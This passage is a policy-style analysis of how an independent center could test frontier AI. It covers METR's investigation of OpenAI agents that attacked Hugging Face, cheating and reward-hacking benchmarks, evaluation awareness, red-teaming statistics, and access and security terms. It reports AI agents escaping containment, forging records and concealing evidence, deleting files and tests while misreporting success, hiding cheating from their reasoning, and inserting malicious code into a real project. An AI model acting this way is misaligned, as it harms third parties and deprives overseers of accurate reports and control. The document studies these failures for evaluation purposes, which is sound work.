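Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and its reasoning as it worked. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the material.

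The way OpenAI selected the transcripts greatly affected what the investigators could conclude. It first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for reconstructing an attack but can't show how many agents stayed out of it. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR could then estimate that, of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, over 90% joined in.

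A good deal remained out of view:

- *Earlier and later events.* OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. This left out message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

- *Causes and repairs.* The investigators agreed not to examine how training had produced this behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough.

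- *The main model.* About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company did not intend to release. METR could not put any questions to it. OpenAI had locked it away, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

- *Forged records.* In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the entries. The forgeries that METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better ones.

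The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that its investigators would have noticed a lie.

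OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. The center would face the same pressure if it depended on invitations.

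A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism of the scope seems fair, because the public would most like an outsider to check OpenAI's safeguards and repairs. But the investigators corrected an important part of the original story, which they could hardly have done from a summary written by OpenAI.

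METR's own proposal is more modest. Companies would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The center could do either if a developer agreed.

### How much a paper trail can prove

A careful reader could have spotted a relevant gap in OpenAI's documents before July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, applies the company's risk assessments to models it has released "and in some cases internally". If OpenAI released a covered model without an assessment, a reviewer could show that it had broken its promise. Showing this for an internal prototype, like the one behind most of the attack, would be much harder, because OpenAI could reply that the prototype was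 not one of those cases.

No one could have predicted the attack from the document, though, or from the grades. The Future of Life Institute's July index, which used evidence up to June 3, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. That ranking may well have been correct. The failure a month later was in OpenAI's containment of its models during testing.

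The public also learns of an incident only if someone notices it and discloses it. Hugging Face noticed, but a victim with weaker monitoring might not have, and OpenAI might then never have made the connection. According to Xinhua, California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, public reports covered about a third of the incidents.

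Reporting laws may not help much with incidents like this one. According to KQED, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. New York's law uses a similar definition and might not have covered it either. KQED also reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no escapes, or may have missed them or kept quiet. If the center ranked companies by their number of reported incidents, it would probably penalize those that look hardest for incidents and report them most openly.

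Both kinds of evidence also come largely from the company itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, noted that outsiders had done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because there were no standardized external audits.

The main reply to these doubts is that a written promise lets outsiders show later that a company contradicted it, even if nobody could verify the promise when the company made it. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Stelling and colleagues could point this out without access to the model.

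Other cases are more contested. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes a similar argument, contrasting OpenAI's public assurances of strict control and constant oversight with what happened in July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

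The reply is convincing for promises as plain as xAI's. But if specific promises get companies into trouble, their lawyers have a good reason to make the next version of the framework vaguer. The many weakened commitments in Zhu's study would fit that explanation, although Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The center could reduce this incentive by grading how specific each framework is, as well as whether the company has kept to it. A company that promised less would have fewer promises to break, but it would get a lower grade for specificity.

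## Testing released models with an ordinary customer's access

The center can also test models itself. Once a developer has released a model, anyone with an account can use it through a chat product or a programming interface, which lets software send it thousands of requests. The center could buy this access the day a model comes out, and would not have to show the developer its questions or its report in advance.

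The center would also test the product the public gets, which testers with closer ties to developers can't always do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could not properly check whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers hacking tests of newer OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results show what the models can do, but not how much of that ability a customer could use despite the safeguards.

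### Designing and grading a test

The center could run tests like Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on December 1, 2026. The tracker consists of 17 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%.

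Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

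AISI defines cheating more narrowly, as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. Deleting the file would count only if the task's rules had put other teams' files off limits. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions both differ.

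Next, the testers write scenarios in which an agent could do the job honestly but could also take an easier shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses jobs with several steps, where an agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data or alter the program that checks its work. Unintended flaws can spoil a scenario, as with the unsolvable targets in OpenAI's July test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recurring flaws in a checklist for designers and presents a program that searches benchmarks for them. The center could run such a search before spending money on a new test.

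A scenario with one agent may also miss how agents behave in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A low score for a model working alone is therefore weak evidence of how hundreds of copies would behave together.

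The testers then hold constant everything that could change the result, including the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and how long it may reason. They run each scenario several times because the same model can behave differently on the same task. Gray Swan has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and runs each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Several scores, such as 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, are not multiples of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have more than one variant, which would bring the total above 125.

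Graders then have to decide which runs involved cheating, and asking the model doesn't work well. In AISI's tests, models often didn't admit to cheating, and CyberScoop reports that they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. Graders therefore have to examine what the model did. For a large test, they will usually need another AI model to read most of the records.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three ways of detecting cheating in programming tasks against human review. An AI judge did very well on clear cases, and hidden extra tests added little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, has less trust in both AI judges and human inspectors, and instead plants ways to cheat in the task so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This should work well for the planted cheats, but an agent can still find one that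 nobody planted.

Human graders can also be wrong when they overrule an automatic one. A researcher writing as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, skimmed some runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and suspected a bug, because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

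Grading errors matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a model cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs, and the grader catches all 8 but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs. That adds about ten false alarms, so the reported rate more than doubles, from 0.8% to 1.8%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same grader would shift the score by less than half a percentage point. The center should have people read every flagged run of a low-scoring model, plus a random sample of the unflagged runs to find cheating the grader missed.

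### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

If a model cheats with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cheating in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, with *p* = 0.8%, a hundred runs would show no cheating about 45% of the time. The center would need 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing cheating at least once.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. By convention, statisticians set this limit at the rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

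| Independent runs, all clean | Chance of this if the true rate is 0.8% | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82% | 11% |
| 100 | 45% | 3% |
| 373 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

A tester who has seen some failures should give a range too. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. By the usual formula, about 140 independent runs would give a range of that width. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, just outside the range, but that score is also uncertain. The tracker therefore doesn't clearly show which of the two cheats less, though it does show clearly that both cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

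### Why repeating a scenario adds less than writing a new one

The formulas above assume that runs are independent, like rolls of a die, but runs of the same scenario are usually more alike than independent runs would be. In the test that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the simulated environments, and nearly all of its cheating occurred in just two environments.

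In an extreme case, a model always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, so it scores 4%. If the center runs every scenario a hundred times, it gets 2,500 results but learns almost nothing that the first 25 did not show. It still can't say how often the model would cheat in situations outside the test, because it has only 25 observations for that purpose.

Real cases lie between this and full independence. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of observations by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, 125 runs spread over 25 scenarios are equivalent to about 42 independent ones, and a clean result would rule out only rates above roughly 7%.

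The center should therefore use a fixed number of runs to cover more scenarios rather than repeat a few many times. With the same *ρ*, 500 runs are equivalent to about 48 independent ones if the center runs 25 scenarios 20 times each, and about 167 if it runs 100 scenarios five times each. Repetition is still useful for measuring how often a known failure occurs, for example whether an attacker would need two attempts or two hundred.

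Even a large set of scenarios reflects its writers' ideas about how agents cheat. peralice reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, while Gray Swan reports 4.1% for both. The ranges that testers publish don't cover such disagreements, which may well be larger than the statistical error.

Scenarios that tempt a model to cheat are also a poor measure of how often it cheats real customers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said the tests were converted. The center could use tests like Gray Swan's to compare models, but it would need records of real sessions, like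 Zhang's, to estimate how often people encounter the problem.

### When the harm is too rare to count

A clean result quickly becomes very weak evidence as harms get rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a model has a given failure rate or half that rate.

Suppose a model complies with either 1% or 0.5% of harmful requests, and a tester who thinks the two rates equally likely tries 520 such requests, the size of a widely used list called AdvBench. If the model refuses them all, the probability that it has the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the riskier model would refuse all 520 requests 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time, so a pass would lower the probability only to about 44%.

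The tester can add requests, but only up to a practical limit. If that limit is 100,000 runs, Kaur calculates that a clean result can't even halve the odds for failure rates below about one in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any weapons risk is that rare, because nobody has measured these rates well. But a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean about ten failures in a million requests, and a single failure could be enough for someone seeking a nerve agent.

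Skilled attackers offer a way around this. In a hypothetical example, a team of chemists and security experts with two weeks to work would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team failed, the odds that the model was unsafe would drop to a ninth of what they were. Kaur estimates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand. To estimate the team's real success rates, the center would have to send the same team against models whose weaknesses the center already knew. A high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test, because if the team could break nine in ten models of either kind, the center would learn nothing from its failure.

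For this kind of harm, the center is also much better placed to show that a model is unsafe than to certify one as safe. A single dangerous answer that the team can reproduce proves that the model can give it, but the team can't rule out such an answer however many refusals it records.

### Models that recognize a test

All of this arithmetic depends on a model behaving in a test as it would for a customer. A model that recognizes the test may behave better, a problem known as evaluation awareness. For one artificial task, peralice added a sentence to the instructions telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, an earlier version, whose rate was 57% without it and 53% with it.

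The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and its author calls it very tentative. Still, it costs little to run, and the center could repeat it on any model it can buy access to. A large drop would be a warning that the model's ordinary scores depend on whether it takes the task to be a test. No drop would be harder to interpret, because being tested may not affect the model's behavior, or the model may have already recognized the test without the extra sentence.

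The second possibility makes the best score on Gray Swan's list, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's own safety report, which found that the model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. The low score could mean that the model rarely cheats, that it is good at spotting tests, or some of each. More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't settle this. If the model behaves a certain way whenever something looks like a test, more runs would measure that behavior more precisely but reveal little about how it behaves otherwise.

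More realistic scenarios should help, especially if the center builds them from real work. Zhang collected real sessions, partly from Transluce's own use of coding agents, and the center could do the same. Many of its 80 researchers presumably use such agents and could donate their records after removing anything private. If a model cheated much more in those sessions than in comparable tests, that would suggest it was recognizing the tests.

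A customer can't look inside a closed model for signs that it recognizes a test, because that requires access to its weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons for placing outside testers within companies, although Apollo hopes to do that work itself.

### Prompts, updates and worn-out benchmarks

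The wording of the instructions can change a score as much as the choice of model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The measured tendency to cheat was 33.0% with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The center should probably publish scores under both kinds of instructions, because some customers will include such warnings and others won't.

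The warnings seemed to make cheating more common in four models. But the study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, exercise and instructions, so each model's rate is based on only 23 runs per set of instructions. With so few runs, a few reversals could easily be due to chance. The average over all the models is much more reliable.

Kouremetis also found that models passed 41.5% of the exercises under the ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by looking up the published solution or reading the file that held the answer. A tester who counted every pass would overstate the models' hacking ability by more than half.

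Weak prompting has the opposite effect, making a model look less capable or easier to control than it is. Gray Swan reported that when members of the public attacked a set of 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants got past a model's safeguards. If the center had hired a few of the participants who failed, it might have concluded that the models were secure.

The number of attempts also affects the result, as in the nerve agent example. Another of Gray Swan's tests hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of following them at least once in 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance on each one would be about 17%.

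Even with good prompts, the model can change during the test. A developer can add a filter or shorten a model's reasoning without changing the product's name. Programming interfaces often offer dated versions that should stay the same, but the filters around them may still change. The center could detect such changes by repeating a small set of scenarios every week. With about 200 independent runs each time, it would probably notice a rise in cheating from 4% to 12%, but not one from 4% to 5%. It should also record the date of every run, so it can discard results from before and after a change instead of averaging them.

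Benchmarks also stop being useful quickly. Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is AISI's hardest hacking test so far, but two OpenAI models had already solved it when AISI published the results. Once every new model solves a test, the test can't show which of them is better at hacking.

Gray Swan's cheating benchmark is approaching the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where several models score close to zero. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. A tester would need about 16,000 independent runs of each model to be reasonably sure of detecting a real difference of that size. The center would do better to write harder scenarios, while keeping some old ones so that it can still compare new models with earlier ones.

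Tests also become less useful if their questions leak into training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. But testing a closed model through its developer's interface means sending the questions to that developer. The center would need either a promise from the developer not to train on the questions or a steady supply of new ones.

### What the terms of service allow

A developer's terms of service may forbid some of these tests. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts for the state's governor, companies' terms often prohibit safety research on their models. Researchers who break these terms risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent testing.

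The risk depends on the test. An AI agent that tidies a shared storage area is doing what customers pay for, and the center would only be watching how it does the job. Repeatedly asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, with increasingly clever disguises, is what a ban on getting around safeguards is meant to stop. Hacking exercises fall in between, because security professionals do similar work for legitimate reasons. Terms differ between companies and change over time, so the center's lawyers would have to read each product's current terms before a test began.

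Losing an account would also damage the results. If the developer closed it after 200 of 1,000 questions, the test would be incomplete and might lack the hardest questions. The closure would still be a finding, since a real attacker might lose an account at the same point. The center should report how many questions it asked before the developer closed the account, as well as how often the model gave a dangerous answer.

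The usual proposal is a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects testers who meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans if they follow published rules, report flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the testers would have to show that they had met these conditions. The proposal is modeled on computer security, where many companies already let outsiders look for flaws in their products.

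Developers could do most of this without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers publish explicit permission for testing, set up a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate against people who find problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes writing similar protection into individual agreements, partly because testers who fear a lawsuit may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

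New York could include a safe harbor in the additions to its AI laws that Hochul has promised. A state law could limit lawsuits for breach of contract and perhaps stop developers from closing the accounts of accredited testers. It couldn't protect anyone from federal computer crime law, so the center would still want the developers' permission for the more aggressive tests.

For customer access, public permission to test would be better than a private agreement between the developer and the center. Under a private agreement, the developer would have to know which account was the center's to exempt it from bans, and could then treat that account differently, even unintentionally. If the developer gave permission to anyone who followed its published rules, the center could test from an ordinary account and identify itself afterwards.

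## Testing with access that the developer grants

With a customer's account, the center can see only a model's inputs and outputs, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued early on that auditors also need to be able to examine and retrain the model itself, and to see how the developer built and tested it.

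*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box tests, which show how a system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues developed the idea into what they call frontier AI auditing. Outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would check a developer's safety claims, examine the whole company, and continue to monitor it. They write that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products.

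### What each kind of access adds

The simplest kind of access is early use of an unreleased model. A tester might then find out whether the model will help someone make a nerve agent before the public can use it, in time for the developer to delay the release or add a filter. The developer may still be changing the model, though, so the tester should repeat part of the test on the final version.

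Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, which hides what the models know. If a chatbot refuses all 1,000 questions about nerve agents, a customer can't tell whether it knows the answers, which matters if someone later finds a way around the refusals. Testing a version without refusal training measures that knowledge more directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well such a "helpful-only" variant could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 but not quite as well as Claude Mythos 5.1.

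Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers usually see a summary at most. The full text can help testers tell whether a model that failed a dangerous task was unable to do it or was holding back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that it was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. However, models often leave their cheating out of their written reasoning, so finding no mention of it is fairly weak evidence that a model didn't cheat.

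If the developer lets a tester retrain the model, the tester can check whether the model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't show it. A model that does badly at a task but becomes good at it after a few dozen examples probably had most of the skill already. Retraining also shows how easily someone could undo a safeguard. AISI studied biological AI models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data, and found that leaving it out worked but that the effect might not survive further training. Some developers sell retraining as a service, but they can screen out the dangerous examples that such a test needs.

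With the weights, the center could study what happens inside a model. That might help explain GPT-6.2 Astra's very low cheating score, which could reflect honesty or skill at spotting tests. Researchers could look for internal activity that appears when they tell the model it is in a test, and check whether the same activity appears in the cheating scenarios. They could then suppress it and see whether the model cheats more. Developers guard their weights closely because a thief who copies them has the whole product. As a compromise, the developer could run the center's experiments on its own computers and send back the results.

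Outside testers can learn from internal records and staff how a model has behaved inside the company. OpenAI told METR (2026) about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal the evidence. Outsiders can also test the company's defenses. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies, which customers could not have looked for.

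### How the American and British governments get access

The federal testing center, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

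The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and the government has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the federal testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

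That announcement gives no testing period or results. The recent evaluations on NIST's news page are mostly of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. The public therefore seems to have learned little from the access American developers granted.

The rules are obscure too. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it had still not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A state center could help by testing the same models and publishing its methods and results.

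Britain's AISI also depends on developers' goodwill. It has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. Its public list of evaluations, like NIST's announcement, doesn't include how much time the developers allowed for testing. Anthropic let AISI test early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage AI safety research.

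In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which an ordinary customer couldn't have tested because Anthropic had kept it from general release over its hacking abilities. The model completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also completed a harder one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% would fit the second result.

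In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The policy is hard to understand because AISI had been able to test the earlier Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that this model was also restricted to selected US organizations. The center is American, so the official's objection wouldn't apply to it. But the White House could still ask developers to let federal testers go first, which might leave the center little time before release.

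### What METR gets, and what it can conclude

METR is probably the best guide to what the center could ask for, because it isn't part of the federal government and works by agreement with each developer. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment but accepts free use of companies' models, as it did in its Hugging Face investigation.

Testers often get little time with a model. Anthropic gave METR (2026) 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, including access to its visible reasoning. It also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) also had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. In that period, a professor who worked at the center one day a week would have two days with the model.

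Even good access may not produce a clear result. In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
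|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

OpenAI had provided the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. But METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. So the conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's own testing, which an outside evaluation is supposed to check.

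METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's rather obvious misbehavior, since this suggested the company would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. To rule that out, a tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, not just a few days' use of the model before release.

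Anthropic has given the most extensive access of this kind. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

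METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the 1.9 estimate is used, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. This is roughly compatible with Anthropic's September statement that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI.

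The same access allowed METR to challenge one of Anthropic's judgments. Its reviewers read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

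### Why developers agree, and why they hold back

Outside testing gives developers credibility, and outsiders may find weaknesses that a developer's own staff missed. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore announced in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

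Trade secrets are the main limit on what testers can share. Anthropic removed from the November assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable and could be greater with a university, because professors consult for companies and a doctoral student who sees one developer's secrets may take a job with a rival a few months later.

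ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes a federal project with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. With such a method, the center might check a figure without seeing the records behind it. But it would have to know which figure to ask for, whereas METR learned a good deal from open-ended interviews.

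Security is another reason for a developer to refuse access. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May someone systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it considers both incidents near misses and has spent more on security.

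Testing also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to answer questions, set up accounts and check reports for secrets. Each additional tester repeats some of that work. If the center asked for the same ten days that METR gets, a developer could fairly reply that METR already does this. The center would have a better case if it offered something new, such as tests by its biologists or hardware engineers.

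### What a network of campuses would need

METR (2026) describes how it protects unreleased models and other confidential information. The right-hand column lists what each measure might require of the center's network.

| METR's practice | What the center would need |
|---|---|
| Background and reference checks, and individual training with mock questioning | One vetting process that every member university accepts |
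| Only the researchers on an evaluation can run the model or see its output | A named team for each test, closed to the rest of a professor's laboratory |
| Code names for unreleased models, even in conversation | The same names and rules on every campus |
| Most services accept logins only from approved devices | Computers that the center issues and controls, in place of personal ones |
| Central logs with automatic alerts, and security tests and audits at least once a year | One security team with authority at all the universities |

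The last of these may be the hardest, because universities run their own networks and don't usually let another institution's staff monitor them. The center could avoid much of the problem by keeping unreleased models at one or two sites. A small team there would run the tests, and the other members would design scenarios and see only the results they needed.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak in a given year. With 80 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%, but with six people it is about 3%.

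Vetting could exclude some of the best candidates. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Stan. A similar rule for an unreleased model would shut out many graduate students and some professors. The center should check for such rules before it promises a developer a particular team.

The center would also have to protect people outside its tests from the models. During one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, but a human developer rejected it. AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Afterwards, AISI searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behavior and began building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls,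 according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests.

If one of the best-funded government testers can make this mistake, a new university center could too. The center should probably begin with tests that need no internet connection. The state's $25 million is meant for its building and equipment, so some of that money could pay for secure rooms and an isolated network.

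### Models that only the developer uses

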